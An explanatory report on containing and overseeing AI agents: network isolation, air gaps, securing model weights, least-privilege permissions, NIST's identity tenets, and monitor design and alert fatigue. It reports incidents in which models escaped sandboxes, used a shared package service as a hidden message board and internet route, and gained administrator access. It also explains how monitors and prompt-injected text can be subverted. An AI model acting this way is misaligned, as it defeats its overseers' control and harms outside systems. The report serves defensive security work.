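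A one-way data link uses hardware to let data travel in only one direction. In a common design, one end of an optical fibre has only a transmitter and the other has only a receiver, so no software at either end can reverse the flow. Engineers can point the link inwards, to supply an agent with documents, or outwards, to send its logs to a monitor. The agent cannot browse the web over the link, because loading a page takes both a request and a reply. An air gap removes even this link, so people have to carry data in and out.

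The first four rows of the table list ways to separate programs and the last four list ways to limit network access, so a developer will usually need at least one from each group.

| Form of isolation | What enforces the boundary | What it still trusts | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted process | The kernel | The kernel, and whoever wrote the restrictions | Very little |
| Container | The kernel | A kernel that other programs share | Little; most software runs normally |
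| Virtual machine | The hypervisor, with help from the processor | The hypervisor and the physical machine | More memory and slower starts |
| Single-use machine | The system that creates and deletes machines | That system, the master copy behind each machine, and any storage that outlasts it | Long tasks lose their progress unless someone saves it elsewhere |
| Segmented network | Firewalls between zones | Every machine with access to two zones | Staff must arrange each legitimate crossing |
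| Default-deny allowlist | A firewall and a monitored gateway | The gateway's software and every approved destination | Tasks stall when they need an unlisted site |
| One-way data link | Hardware that carries data in one direction | The incoming data, or the people who act on what comes out | No browsing or other two-way exchange |
| Air gap | The absence of a connection | The people and devices that carry data across | No live information; staff may have to work on site |

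### Why "no internet" may still mean a connection

"No internet access" can mean that developers have configured an agent's machine not to use the internet or that they have left it without a connection. Willison (2026), in *What we learned today about this ChatGPT “container” environment*, reports experiments on the container in which ChatGPT runs code. That code had no general internet access, but package managers, which fetch software components, could still download through internal proxies, and a separate tool could fetch files from certain public addresses. The container therefore had routes to the outside, and software controlled what could use them.

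Removing the physical connection to a network is more reliable than blocking it with a software rule, which works only while the software has no exploitable flaw, the rule covers every route and nobody changes it by mistake. An agent cannot send data over a missing cable, even if it finds a flaw in the firewall. A missing cable is also easier to verify, though an inspector has to check for wireless hardware and remote-maintenance links as well. A statement in the prompt, such as the one in Anthropic's tests, offers no protection by itself.

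Capable models are good at finding gaps in software rules. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that a model had spent an hour finding a way past its sandbox's restrictions to publish a benchmark result. The US guidance tells developers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. Developers also keep creating new gaps. In September, an anonymous security engineer at OpenAI responded to repeated advice to just disconnect the models by explaining that thousands of researchers build, change and test the company's training environments, which need access to many different tools and resources.

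OpenAI has since partly followed that advice. On 20 September one of its models used a misconfiguration to reach the internet, and the company suspended training work for the rest of the month. In October it announced that its most advanced models would train without access to the open internet, using a large indexed collection of stored web pages and simulated online environments instead. Before the change, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from their sandboxes, which exposed a series of weaknesses. Anthropic had begun to restrict its newer models' access two weeks earlier.

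Stored pages remove the need for a live connection during training, which makes a strict boundary much more practical. But OpenAI's plan still relies on sandboxes, and the announcement does not necessarily mean that data centres will be disconnected from outside networks. It is also unclear whether models will learn as well from copies and simulations as from the open web.

### Services that isolated machines share

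Two sandboxes with no direct connection can still affect each other through a service that both use. If both can save files to the same store, an agent in one can save a note and an agent in the other can read it, which gives them a message channel even though the firewall blocks all traffic between their machines. A store that serves 1,200 sandboxes creates a possible channel between every pair of them, about 720,000 in total.

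Shared services often have more network access than the machines they serve, because they fetch things those machines cannot reach. An agent that takes control of such a service gains the same access. In 2026, agents used OpenAI's package service as a message board and a route to the internet.

The US agencies advise developers to limit communication between agents to intended channels. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC also wants firms to separate the places where agents run, the infrastructure that supports them and the inference service, which runs the model and returns its output. For especially risky work, the NCSC's most robust option is a disconnected environment with tools and information downloaded in advance. If each sandbox has its own copy of these, the agents don't need a shared package service. This takes extra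 storage, and the developer has to guess beforehand what each task will need.

An agent's commands usually run on one machine and its model on another, so a sandbox with no internet access may still exchange messages at every step with the inference service that runs the model. This connection is easy to overlook, and thousands of other agents may be using the same service. This is a good reason for the NCSC to require a locally hosted model at the top of its network scale.

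### Keeping the model's weights in

A sandbox around an agent's commands does not protect the model itself. A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, which are stored in files that people or programs can copy. Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model. The original owner can close accounts, block network traffic and switch off all its own machines, but this will not stop a copy on someone else's computers. The copy also runs without the filters and monitors the owner placed around the original.

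A thief could take the weights, or an agent could send them out. The US agencies ask developers to pay particular attention to channels for copying weights and for "unmonitored model inference", which means running the model where nobody is watching. If an agent started another instance of its model on the developer's own hardware but outside the monitoring system, the developer would lose control of that instance even though the weights had never left the developer's hardware.

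Limiting the speed of outgoing connections makes a model's weights slow to steal, because the files are so large. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each fills a terabyte, so copying it at no more than one megabyte per second takes at least a million seconds, or more than 11 days. Written answers need far less capacity, so the limit need not get in users' way. But the limit only delays theft, so somebody has to notice the steady flow of data, and the thief must have no faster route, such as a drive that an employee carries out. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced limits of this kind.

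In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, proposed five security levels for model weights, each defined by the attackers it should withstand. The lowest should stop amateurs, and the third should stop criminal syndicates and insiders. The highest should stop the most capable states, even when they make the theft a top priority. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* lists more basic measures, including segmented networks, encryption, limits on who can start or change training, and secure enclaves, which protect data while a computer is processing it. RAND also recommends tracking and destroying old hardware so that nobody can recover weights from it.

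Outsiders cannot easily tell how close developers come to RAND's upper security levels. The security standard that Anthropic adopted in May 2025 aimed to stop most attackers, including organised criminals, but not states that singled the company out. This was only a stated aim, and it is now well over a year old. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents gained administrator access to a cluster in its research network. Someone trying to steal model weights would want the same sort of access, though the incident does not show that the agents could have copied any. A company at RAND's third level is supposed to withstand attacks that start inside its network.

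### The scientists' letter of October 2026

On 13 October 2026, scientists published an open letter about AI models that can find and exploit software flaws. The news agency dpa-AFX counted 463 signatories from 34 countries, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. By 19 October the list had 499 names, according to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026). CNA reports that Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign.

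The letter makes three requests:

- Organisations that develop, deploy or test cyber-capable models should immediately adopt high-assurance containment, and should "initially default to air gapping" these models.
- An international body should set standards for alignment and for containment methods that allow more access than an air gap does. It should also record containment failures.
- Organisations must report security incidents that involve a containment failure to this body, which would eventually make them public.

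The signatories want the air gap as a starting point until there are agreed standards for connecting such models safely, which could take a long time. The Center for AI Safety expects that strengthening computer security enough for robust containment will take years, and that AI capabilities will advance much faster.

Reports of the letter differ on what an air gap is. NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI* describes models "physically cut off from the internet", whereas dpa-AFX's definition allows a computer to be isolated "physically or logically". Under dpa-AFX's definition, a company could leave the network cable connected and call a firewall rule an air gap. The proposed body would have to choose a definition before anyone could check whether a developer had complied.

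According to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*, the letter also concedes that ordinary competence would have prevented some of the incidents, which it calls "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". This weakens the case for going as far as an air gap. A properly enforced allowlist would probably have stopped the agents in AISI's and Anthropic's tests, where the internet was open. The OpenAI case supports the letter better, because agents repeatedly got through a boundary meant to keep them off the internet.

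#### Realistic tests

For a generation, technology firms have studied dangerous software in sandboxes with no outside connection. Some security specialists now suggest giving certain AI models controlled access to realistic online environments, including the internet. One of them, Dan Lahav, the chief executive of the testing company Irregular, argues in Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) that testers must get a model as close as possible to the threat they are trying to measure. Irregular supplied the misconfigured tests in which Claude broke into real companies, so it has direct experience of what can go wrong and an interest in how the industry tests models.

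His argument has force, because a sealed test can make a model look safer than it is. A model that fails without current documentation or the usual software tools may succeed once it has them, and a developer who relied on the sealed test would then release it with too little protection. But developers can build their own target networks and supply stored copies of the web, which gives a test realistic targets and tools without putting strangers at risk. Federico Charosky, founder of the security firm Quorum Cyber, objects that models are already being tested on the internet, "intentionally or not", but past accidents are a poor reason to allow more.

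In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that a real system was part of an exercise. A model trained in realistic simulations of the internet might make this mistake more easily on the real internet. Whoever builds the simulation therefore still needs a boundary that works when the model mistakes a real system for a simulated one.

#### Agents that need connections

An air gap is least practical for agents in everyday use. The dental agent cannot rebook an appointment without reaching the clinic's website. The letter covers deployment as well as testing, and it applies to some models that people already use. According to InfoCom, the models that broke into Hugging Face's systems were GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger one that OpenAI had not yet released. Developers who applied the default strictly would have to withdraw products already in use or stop them from doing most of the work customers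 want.

The letter's signatories accept that some agents will need network connections. They ask developers to weigh the actions they permit against their limited ability to predict what a model will do, and describe finding the right balance as a major challenge for AI and security researchers. The burden of justifying each connection therefore falls on the developer.

Air gaps also burden developers. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that cutting AI data centres off from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He questioned whether the safety benefits would justify this for a company acting alone. A common standard would partly address his concern, since competitors would face the same burden. But the letter has no legal force, so a developer that follows it today would still be acting alone.

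#### People and data as a way out

A disconnected system can still affect the outside world through the people who use it. Its output is useful only if people see it, so someone carries its reports, designs or code to other machines. A colleague may then install flawed code on a machine with full internet access. An air gap would not have prevented the data exposure at Meta, where a person made the harmful change. Documents that staff bring in to the system can also cause trouble if they contain hidden instructions for the agent.

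An air gap is still useful despite this objection. It prevents an agent from attacking outside systems directly and at machine speed, and it gives people a chance to examine what comes out. They may not be able to do this well, because moving a model's code on a drive does not make it easier to understand.

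## How are an agent's permissions limited, and why is this harder than for ordinary software?

A firewall may let the dental agent reach the clinic's website, but the agent's permissions determine whether it can book or cancel appointments there or read the patient's medical notes.

Under the principle of least privilege, each user and program gets only the permissions its job needs. The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included it in a list of security principles they published in 1975. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Designing Agentic AI Systems with the ORCHIDEAS Framework* still calls their list the bedrock of security engineering. Two other principles on the list make least privilege work in practice. With fail-safe defaults, the system refuses anything that nobody has explicitly allowed. With complete mediation, it checks every access, not just the first.

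Least privilege is fairly easy to apply to a payroll program. Its developer can read the code, list the files it uses and grant access only to those, and the list stays correct until someone changes the code. Nobody can write such a list for an agent, because it chooses its steps as it goes. The same errand may need only a calendar one day but a mailbox, a map and a payment form the next. In August 2026, NIST's *Back to the Future* warned that agents working from broad instructions can try many paths unpredictably and may use tools or data nobody expected. Whoever sets the permissions therefore has to guess, and risks either blocking the agent's work or leaving it with unneeded access when something goes wrong.

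Agents also receive both their instructions and the material they work on as text, so a stranger's email can influence what an agent does with its owner's authority. And an agent can pass work to other agents, which have their own permissions.

### Identity, credentials and decisions

Many people give an agent their own password. The services it uses then can't tell the agent from the person, so they can't give it less access than the person has, and their records can't show which of the two acted. An agent therefore needs its own identity, linked to whoever operates it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which six cyber agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance wrote together and released in May 2026, recommends giving every agent its own cryptographic keys and an entry in a trusted register. Services should refuse any agent not in the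 register.

The agent also needs credentials. The quickest option is an API key, a secret string that a program sends with each request. A service accepts the key from anyone who has it, and the key usually gives access to everything the service offers. NIST notes that developers often leave these keys unprotected in settings files and logs.

A short-lived token is safer than a permanent key. The dental agent's token might identify the agent and the woman it acts for, and let it read her calendar at one service until 10.15. A thief who copied the token could not use it at the clinic or the bank, or anywhere after 10.15. Some systems also tie the token to a secret key that never leaves the agent's machine, so a stolen copy is useless by itself. According to NIST, standards for such narrow tokens already exist, so most developers who use permanent keys do so for speed and not for lack of an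 alternative.

In a well-designed system, a separate program called the policy decision point then decides whether each request may go ahead. It checks the agent's identity, the action and the target against fixed rules, so the same request under the same conditions always gets the same result. For example, one rule might allow a scheduling agent to create appointments for the person it works for, but to cancel them only after that person confirms.

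The Five Eyes agencies want this check for every request, a principle that Saltzer and Schroeder named complete mediation more than half a century ago. They show why with a hypothetical case. A company's customer-support agent gets broad access at start-up and keeps relying on that approval. An attacker takes over a scheduling component that the agent uses, and can then reach sensitive account functions because nothing checks the later requests. From there the attacker moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

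Finally, the operator must be able to withdraw permissions, including any that the agent has passed on. Suppose the dental agent asks a second agent to compare travel times. In a careful design, the second agent gets a narrower token with its own expiry time, and the system records which token it came from. An operator who revokes the original can then find and cancel every token derived from it. If the first agent instead hands over a copy of a permanent key, the system has no record of the link.

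Even a good revocation system can take time to cut off an agent's access. Some services verify a token's digital signature without checking with the issuer that the token is still valid, so they continue to accept a revoked token until it expires. The delay is at most ten minutes if tokens expire after ten minutes, but a one-year token could keep working for most of a year after it is revoked.

### Why the decision must sit outside the model

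A developer can write "never cancel an appointment without asking" in an agent's prompt, and the model will usually comply. But the prompt only influences what the model writes. If the model still produces a request to cancel, a harness with the necessary permission will carry it out. If the harness lacks that permission, the cancellation fails regardless of what the model wrote or why.

AWS's *Design principles*, written for customers of Amazon's cloud business, gives similar advice: "The agent itself is not a trust boundary". The Five Eyes agencies warn that agents may bypass their instructions to achieve an objective. They describe an imaginary agent that installs security updates and can write to any file on the company's computers. A malicious employee asks it to apply an update and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. Telling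 the agent in its prompt to preserve logs might have prevented this, but letting it write only to the folders that hold software certainly would have.

An outside decision program can check which agent is asking to do what, but not whether the action is wise. Permissions therefore reduce the damage from an agent's poor judgement without improving that judgement. For example, the program treats the dental agent's cancellation the same way whether or not the clinic has another slot that week.

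Refusing an agent access also stops it only if it has no other way in. In one of Anthropic's test incidents, the model used credentials it found on a security company's system to get further into that company. NIST expects agents to exploit forgotten credentials in this way, and tells organisations to manage keys across all their systems, including keys they didn't issue to agents.

### The confused deputy

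A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. The attacker doesn't need to steal a password because the program already has access.

The Five Eyes agencies illustrate this with a purchasing agent. For convenience, a company gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only at the start. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and sends carefully worded requests through it. The agent changes contracts and approves payments that the attacker could not have approved directly. The logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every action, so the company takes longer to notice.

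Ordinary programs can also be confused deputies, but usually because of a specific flaw that a programmer can find and fix. Text alone can be enough to mislead an agent. For example, a supplier's invoice might contain a sentence asking the agent to update the supplier's bank details, and the agent has to work out whether to record this as information or follow it as an instruction.

NIST's approach combines four defences, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*: controlled delegation, least privilege, rules kept separate from the agent, and deterministic decisions. With controlled delegation, each request carries the identity of the person the agent is working for, so a service can refuse anything that person isn't allowed to do. This isn't enough if an agent working for a finance clerk reads an invoice whose text tells it to change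 the bank details, because the request carries the clerk's authority and the service accepts it. Least privilege would stop the change if permission to handle invoices did not include permission to edit bank details. Separate rules and deterministic decisions ensure that text in an invoice cannot alter that limit or influence whether it is applied.

### NIST's ten tenets

In February 2026, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asked industry how AI agents differ from other software and how identity standards need to change. NIST received more than 600 responses and, on 27 October, published ten tenets based partly on them in Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). The tenets apply to both companies and consumers, and organisations should adjust them to the risk of the agent's actions.

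Biometric Update reports that NIST acknowledges current standards and technology do not yet fully meet every tenet. The table lists the main requirements alongside the obstacles NIST had described in August. The tenets also call for a tamper-evident record of the agent's actions.

| Requirement | In the dental example | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| An identity of its own, traceable to whoever launched the agent | The clinic's records name both the agent and the woman | Consumer services struggle to tell agents from people; work on agent credentials tied to a user is at an early stage |
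| Minimal access | The agent sees free slots but no medical notes | Broad permissions based on job roles persist even in modern systems |
| Temporary, revocable access | Its permissions end with the errand | Mostly habit: the standards exist, but developers still use permanent keys |
| Controlled delegation | The agent that compares travel times gets two addresses and nothing else | Specifications for narrowing permissions along a chain of agents are still in development |
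| Fixed rules, separate from what the agent decides to try | A separate program checks each booking request | An agent that runs under a user's own account on a laptop is hard to manage centrally |
| Human involvement when the stakes rise | The woman confirms before the agent cancels | There may be no standard for this, and people who get too many requests stop reading them |

Some of these obstacles can be fixed with better habits alone, while others need new technology. A company could replace its permanent keys this year, but it has less control over a customer who gives an agent her password, because the agent's request looks like hers. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, told NIST in March that the systems agents rely on for identity and access are "still maturing" in their use and deployment.

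### How the international guidance compares

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, came out in July with a companion report on managing agents. Least privilege is the first of the report's ten principles. The contributors and the Five Eyes agencies mostly agree on least privilege, but they attach permissions to different things.

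The Five Eyes agencies base an agent's permissions on its registered identity and role, and add temporary credentials for sensitive actions. The Singapore contributors want developers to tie permissions to the current task instead of to a lasting identity, and to adjust them as the task changes. Under a purely role-based system, the dental agent might keep its access to the calendar as long as it remained a scheduling agent, whereas a task-based system would remove that access once the agent had booked the appointment. The two approaches differ less in practice, because the Five Eyes agencies also recommend credentials that expire when a job is complete.

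Task-based permissions are tighter, but somebody has to define the task. If the system relied on the model's own description of the task, a misled model could widen its access by describing a bigger job, and the limit would again depend on the model. To prevent this, the Singapore contributors require explicit authorisation for any wider access, and the Five Eyes agencies bar agents from changing their own privileges.

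The Five Eyes agencies are stricter about where to use agents, advising organisations to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access. The Singapore contributors focus on who should be responsible for each safeguard: developers build the checks, the organisations that deploy agents set the limits, and cloud companies supply isolated places to run them. Dividing the work this way addresses a weakness shown by the misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

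Neither document is binding. Their agreement shows that security specialists accept the principle, but not how much harm it prevents.

### When harmless permissions combine

Reviewers who apply least privilege usually look at one identity at a time. In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) argues that this is not enough for agents, because they can act through one another. For example, an agent with no access to salary records may be able to approve someone else's access to them. Parisel proposes an additional principle, least autonomy, which limits what agents can bring about together.

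A company might use two agents to handle invoices. The intake agent reads emails from suppliers and adds the invoices it accepts to an approved list. The payment agent reads that list and the bank balance, and sends the payments. A reviewer would find both sets of permissions sensible, because the intake agent can't access the bank account and the payment agent never sees an email from outside.

Parisel's method is to draw an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something that the second reads. Agents that can message each other get arrows in both directions, because a reply can influence whoever asked. Parisel's diagrams contain only agents, but it helps to add the supplier and the bank account:

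```
supplier --email--> intake agent --approved list--> payment agent --payment--> bank account
```

An agent's total reach, which Parisel calls its effective autonomy, consists of its own permissions plus those of every agent it can get to by following the arrows. For an agent *U*, with *A*(*V*) standing for the direct permissions of agent *V*:

total reach of *U* = the union of *A*(*V*) over *U* itself and every *V* reachable from *U*

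| Party | Direct permissions | Total reach |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | 1: send email to the company | 6: that one, plus everything both agents can do |
| Intake agent | 2: read the mailbox; write to the approved list | 5: those two, plus the payment agent's three |
| Payment agent | 3: read the approved list; read the balance; send payments | 3: no arrow leads back to the intake agent |

The intake agent has no permission to spend money, but it can cause a payment by putting an invoice on the list. A supplier can also cause one by sending a convincing enough email. The company would then pay a false invoice even though both agents stayed within their permissions.

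The company can fix this by removing the direct connection between the agents. The intake agent would write to a list of proposed invoices that the payment agent cannot read. A simple program would move an invoice to the approved list only if it matched an order placed by an employee and the bank details already on file. The intake agent could still propose a false invoice, but it would be paid only if it matched a genuine order, and the money would go to the genuine supplier's account.

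#### Which arrows matter

A large company would have too many arrows to examine, so Parisel scores them and keeps those at or above a threshold. For two agents linked by a shared file, the calculation takes each pairing of something the first agent can write with something the second can read, and uses the highest result:

score = *F* × 2^−(2*D* + 1)

*F* is a weight between 1 and 2 that reflects how sensitive the two items are. *D* is the depth in the company's structure of the smallest unit that contains both items, where the whole company has depth 0. Items from distant parts of the company therefore score higher than items from the same team.

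Suppose the bank balance has a weight of 1.75. If the approved list belongs to the purchasing division and the balance to the treasury division, only the whole company contains both, so *D* is 0 and the score is 1.75 × ½ = 0.875. Parisel uses a threshold of 0.21875 in an example, so this arrow would count. But if both items belong to one team two levels down, *D* is 2 and the score is 1.75 × 1/32, or about 0.055. The analysis would then omit the arrow, even though getting a false invoice paid would be just as easy.

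Parisel acknowledges that the score measures organisational distance and sensitivity, not the harm an action can do, and expects ordinary least-privilege controls to cover agents that work closely together. A company that relied on the score alone would miss the invoice fraud in a small finance team, where such fraud may be most likely.

A system meets Parisel's standard for least autonomy if no agent's total reach exceeds a set limit, someone has explicitly permitted every remaining arrow, and no forbidden combination exists, such as an agent that can influence whoever approves its own access. The analysis deliberately assumes the worst by counting any possible influence as an arrow, even if no one has used it or it gives only partial control over what it points to. If all the agents can message each other, as OpenAI's agents did through their unsanctioned board, they may all have the same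 total reach, and the operator then learns only that nothing separates them. Parisel demonstrates the method on an invented company, so its value in a real one, with thousands of poorly documented permissions, is still unknown.

### What agent projects have in place

In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) examined 157 open-source agent projects as they stood in May 2026. Each project had at least 100 stars on GitHub and let a model take actions such as running commands or editing files. The researchers searched the code, settings, documentation and tests for ways the agent could act and for controls on those actions.

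Nearly all the projects had some controls, but coverage was patchy. The percentages below are shares of the projects that faced each risk.

| Missing control | Share without it |
|---|---|
| Protection of passwords and keys from tools and logs | 36.1% |
| Rules on which actions the agent may take, where it can reach a network or outside service | 34.6% |
| Isolation for running commands | 30.4% |
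| Isolation for access to files | 30.1% |
| A register of added plugins and tools | 27.1% |
| Limits on which websites a browsing agent can use | 26.9% |

In 152 of the 157 projects, an agent had several routes to similar powers, so a control on one route might not cover the others. For example, an agent might need the user's approval to run a command from the chat window, but not to run the same command through a plugin or in an automatic mode. Checks at the moment of action were more common than limits set in advance. Among those 152 projects, 93 per cent had some form of approval or authorisation, but only 70 per cent isolated the agent and 66 per cent had rules on permitted actions.

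Testing was even weaker. Most of the 157 projects had ordinary software tests, but only eight had tests that attack the agent, for example by trying to mislead it with hostile text. The other 149 therefore had little evidence of how well their controls would work if the agent became a confused deputy, tricked into misusing its permissions.

These figures describe only what is visible in the projects' files. A control listed there may not work, and a company running one of these agents may have added its own controls. The sample leans towards coding and browsing agents and excludes closed commercial products. The researchers settled disagreements by discussion and did not measure how often they had agreed independently. Still, the results fit Hu's finding that many agent projects isolate their agents weakly or not at all.

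### Why people widen permissions

Narrow permissions interrupt an agent's work, and the interruptions add up over many steps. If a task takes 40 steps and each independently has a 98 per cent chance of falling within the agent's permissions, the agent will finish without interruption only about 45 per cent of the time (0.98^40). Raising the chance for each step to 99.5 per cent increases that figure to 82 per cent, and the simplest way to do this is to grant more access. The person who grants it saves time immediately, while the harm may come months later and affect somebody else.

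NIST warns that asking the user for permission at each obstacle can wear people down. Attackers already exploit this fatigue by sending someone login requests until the person approves one to stop them. An agent that asks too often can likewise train its user to click "allow" automatically, and the approval then gives a false impression that somebody considered the request. NIST concludes that for consumers the secure option also has to be the easy one. It bases these warnings on public comments and long experience with passwords and logins, not on a measurement of how often people widen an agent's permissions.

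Developers and organisations can reduce the interruptions without giving an agent full access. Some developers are working on having the user approve a plan before the agent starts, so that it needs to ask again only if it departs from the plan. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest starting with little access, adding more as the agent proves reliable and taking it back after failures. An organisation can also allow more access where mistakes would do little harm. The dental agent could check the clinic's free slots all day without asking, as long as it had to ask before cancelling the woman's existing appointment.

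## Who watches the system, and can the records be trusted?

An agent can do harm without exceeding its permissions. The payment agent that paid a false invoice, for example, had permission to pay every invoice on its list. People therefore also need monitors and audit logs to see what an agent does with its access. Both can miss important actions, and an agent with enough access can interfere with them.

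### What each view shows

In their October 2026 guidance, the US agencies ask developers to monitor the model, the harness, the network and the host machine (the computer that runs the agent's commands), according to the National Law Review.

Monitoring the model means reading its outputs, including the written reasoning that many models produce before they act. This reasoning can reveal a plan before the model carries it out, and it is the only direct indication of why the model did something. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.7 noted in its reasoning that a target was real and carried on, so a live monitor might have interrupted it. But developers report that written reasoning can omit what influenced a model's behaviour, so an action may be harmful even if the reasoning looks innocent. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) lists unobservable reasons for decisions among the problems that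 existing incident-response frameworks don't handle adequately.

The harness can record every tool request and its result, including requests it refused. But if an agent asks to run a script, the harness may record a single command while the script opens hundreds of files and contacts several other machines. Host monitoring can record the files and programs, and network monitoring the connections. Encryption usually hides their contents, so a network monitor mainly shows where data went, how much was sent and when.

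Security teams already watch hosts and networks for unusual volume or speed and for known attack patterns. SC Media's *How to Build an AI Agent Incident Response Program* points out that an agent can look normal by all these measures while exceeding its task. The dental agent's premature cancellation, for example, would cross the network as one short encrypted message to an approved website.

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the agencies' four layers leave out accounts and tokens. Parnes is an executive at a security vendor, so he has a commercial interest, but the layers do omit them. If an agent copies a token to another computer and someone uses it there, the original host and network may have no record of it, but the service that accepts the token can still record its use. An operator has to know which credentials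 exist to check those records. Saul (2026), who manages the team that helps Amazon's cloud customers with security incidents, advises them to list API keys, service accounts and delegation tokens before anything goes wrong.

| View | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model outputs and reasoning | Plans, stated reasons, signs that the agent has misunderstood its task | Influences the model did not write down |
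| Harness | Each tool request, its result and any refusal | What a program does after the agent starts it |
| Host machine | Programs, files and changes to settings | The purpose of an action, and its effects on other machines |
| Network | Destinations, timing and amounts of data | Encrypted content, and misuse of approved destinations |
| Accounts | Which credential someone used, where and for what | Who acted, if a person and an agent share the credential |

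Someone has to combine these views, which is hard when each system keeps its own records. NIST (2026) drew on three workshops and a literature review to list the obstacles to monitoring AI systems after release. They include logs scattered across many machines and the lack of widely accepted standards for monitoring tools, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Report Examines Barriers to Monitoring AI Systems*. If each task has a reference number that every system copies into its records, an investigator can match the dental agent's request in the harness with the connection it caused and the change at the clinic.

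A monitor also needs to know what an agent is allowed to do. The agencies ask operators to define each agent's intended boundary and scope of action in advance. Without that definition, a monitor can report that the dental agent opened a bank's website, but not whether the visit was within the agent's scope.

### Three kinds of independence

A monitor is little use if the agent can switch it off or edit its findings. The agencies therefore ask developers to keep agents from reaching the monitoring processes or the logs. Protecting the monitor is harder when it is a language model, because it has to read text that the agent wrote or collected. That text may contain instructions aimed at the monitor, much as an invoice can contain instructions aimed at a payment agent. The agencies advise developers to treat everything the monitor reads as a possible attack on it, and to have people and AI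 systems try to defeat it.

A broken monitor can also be mistaken for one with nothing to report, since neither raises an alarm. One remedy is for the monitor to send a regular signal to a separate machine, which raises an alarm if the signal stops. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies want developers to have a shutdown policy for monitor outages and tampering. A working monitor can also miss activity if its data is incomplete. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw METR found at Anthropic that could make the company's systems misclassify an agent's traffic, so that the monitor would probably never examine it.

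Independence also means that the monitor does not share the agent's blind spots. Suppose a developer uses a second copy of a model to check the first. If the model wrongly believes that a live website is part of a simulation, the copy may well believe it too. The same problem limits the value of adding more monitors. Take two monitors that each miss 5 per cent of harmful actions, in a system where agents take ten harmful actions a day:

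- If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss the same action 0.25 per cent of the time (0.05 × 0.05), or about once in 40 days.
- If they always make the same mistakes, both miss 5 per cent, or one action every two days, and the second monitor has added nothing.

Real pairs of monitors will fall somewhere in between. A developer can move them towards the better result by using models from different families, or by giving the monitors different data, such as the harness's records for one and network traffic for the other. For investigations after an incident, the agencies recommend that people verify the key facts and that models from outside the agent's family cross-check them. People can't do all of this by hand. Charnock and colleagues report that METR and Redwood had to leave much of their analysis of the Hugging Face attack to AI agents that were often unreliable.

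The people who review alarms also need to be independent of the team whose work would stop if an alarm proved real. A team that has spent weeks preparing a training run has a strong reason to find an innocent explanation for an alarm, and its manager has a reason to accept one. At OpenAI, responders worked out in June what the agents were doing, but the run continued for another week. Charnock and colleagues propose that outside evaluators examine whether monitors cover important activity and flag harm reliably, and whether staff review the flags and escalate them properly.

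Complete separation can make review harder, because reviewers who know little about a project will struggle more to tell a strange but legitimate action from a harmful one. SC Media also warns against building a separate monitoring system for agents, which it says produces a second screen that nobody watches. It recommends sending the agents' records to the security tools that analysts already use. Review can still be independent under this arrangement if the security department runs those tools and reports to senior management separately from the project team. The project team can then explain what its agents were supposed to do, while someone outside the team decides whether to accept the explanation.

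### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day and ten of them are harmful. The company has a monitor that flags 95 per cent of harmful actions and only 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. On an average day it produces:

- true alarms: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5;
- false alarms: 999,990 × 0.001, or about 1,000.

Only about one in 106 alarms is real (9.5 of roughly 1,010). The monitor is accurate in the ordinary sense, but harmless actions are so common that even a tiny error rate produces far more false alarms than true ones.

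At five minutes per alarm, reviewing them all takes about 84 hours a day, which is six hours each for 14 people. Each reviewer would handle about 72 alarms a day and find a real one on roughly two days out of three. Because 99 per cent of the alarms are false, reviewers learn from experience not to worry about them. Someone who dismissed every alarm unread would be right 99 per cent of the time, so a manager who measured only the share of correct decisions could not tell this person from a careful colleague.

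A better monitor would help, but for half its alarms to be real, it could flag only about one harmless action in 105,000, compared with one in 1,000 now. The company could also narrow its rules, which would reduce false alarms but make the monitor more likely to miss new kinds of failure. SC Media describes this as a choice between missed incidents and alert fatigue.

Staged review partly avoids that choice. A fast monitor checks every action, a slower one examines only the flagged actions in more detail, and people review those it passes on. Suppose the slower monitor passes on 90 per cent of the true alarms and 2 per cent of the false ones.

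| Per day | One monitor | With a second check |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms that reach a person | 9.5 | 8.6 |
| False alarms that reach a person | 1,000 | 20 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 0.9% | 30% |
| Review time at five minutes each | 84 hours | 2.4 hours |
| Harmful actions that no person reviews | 0.5 | 1.5 |

One reviewer could now spend 12 minutes on each alarm and still finish within six hours. But almost three times as many harmful actions now go unreviewed. The company is better off with the second check if tired reviewers, faced with all thousand alarms, would have missed more than about a tenth of the true ones.

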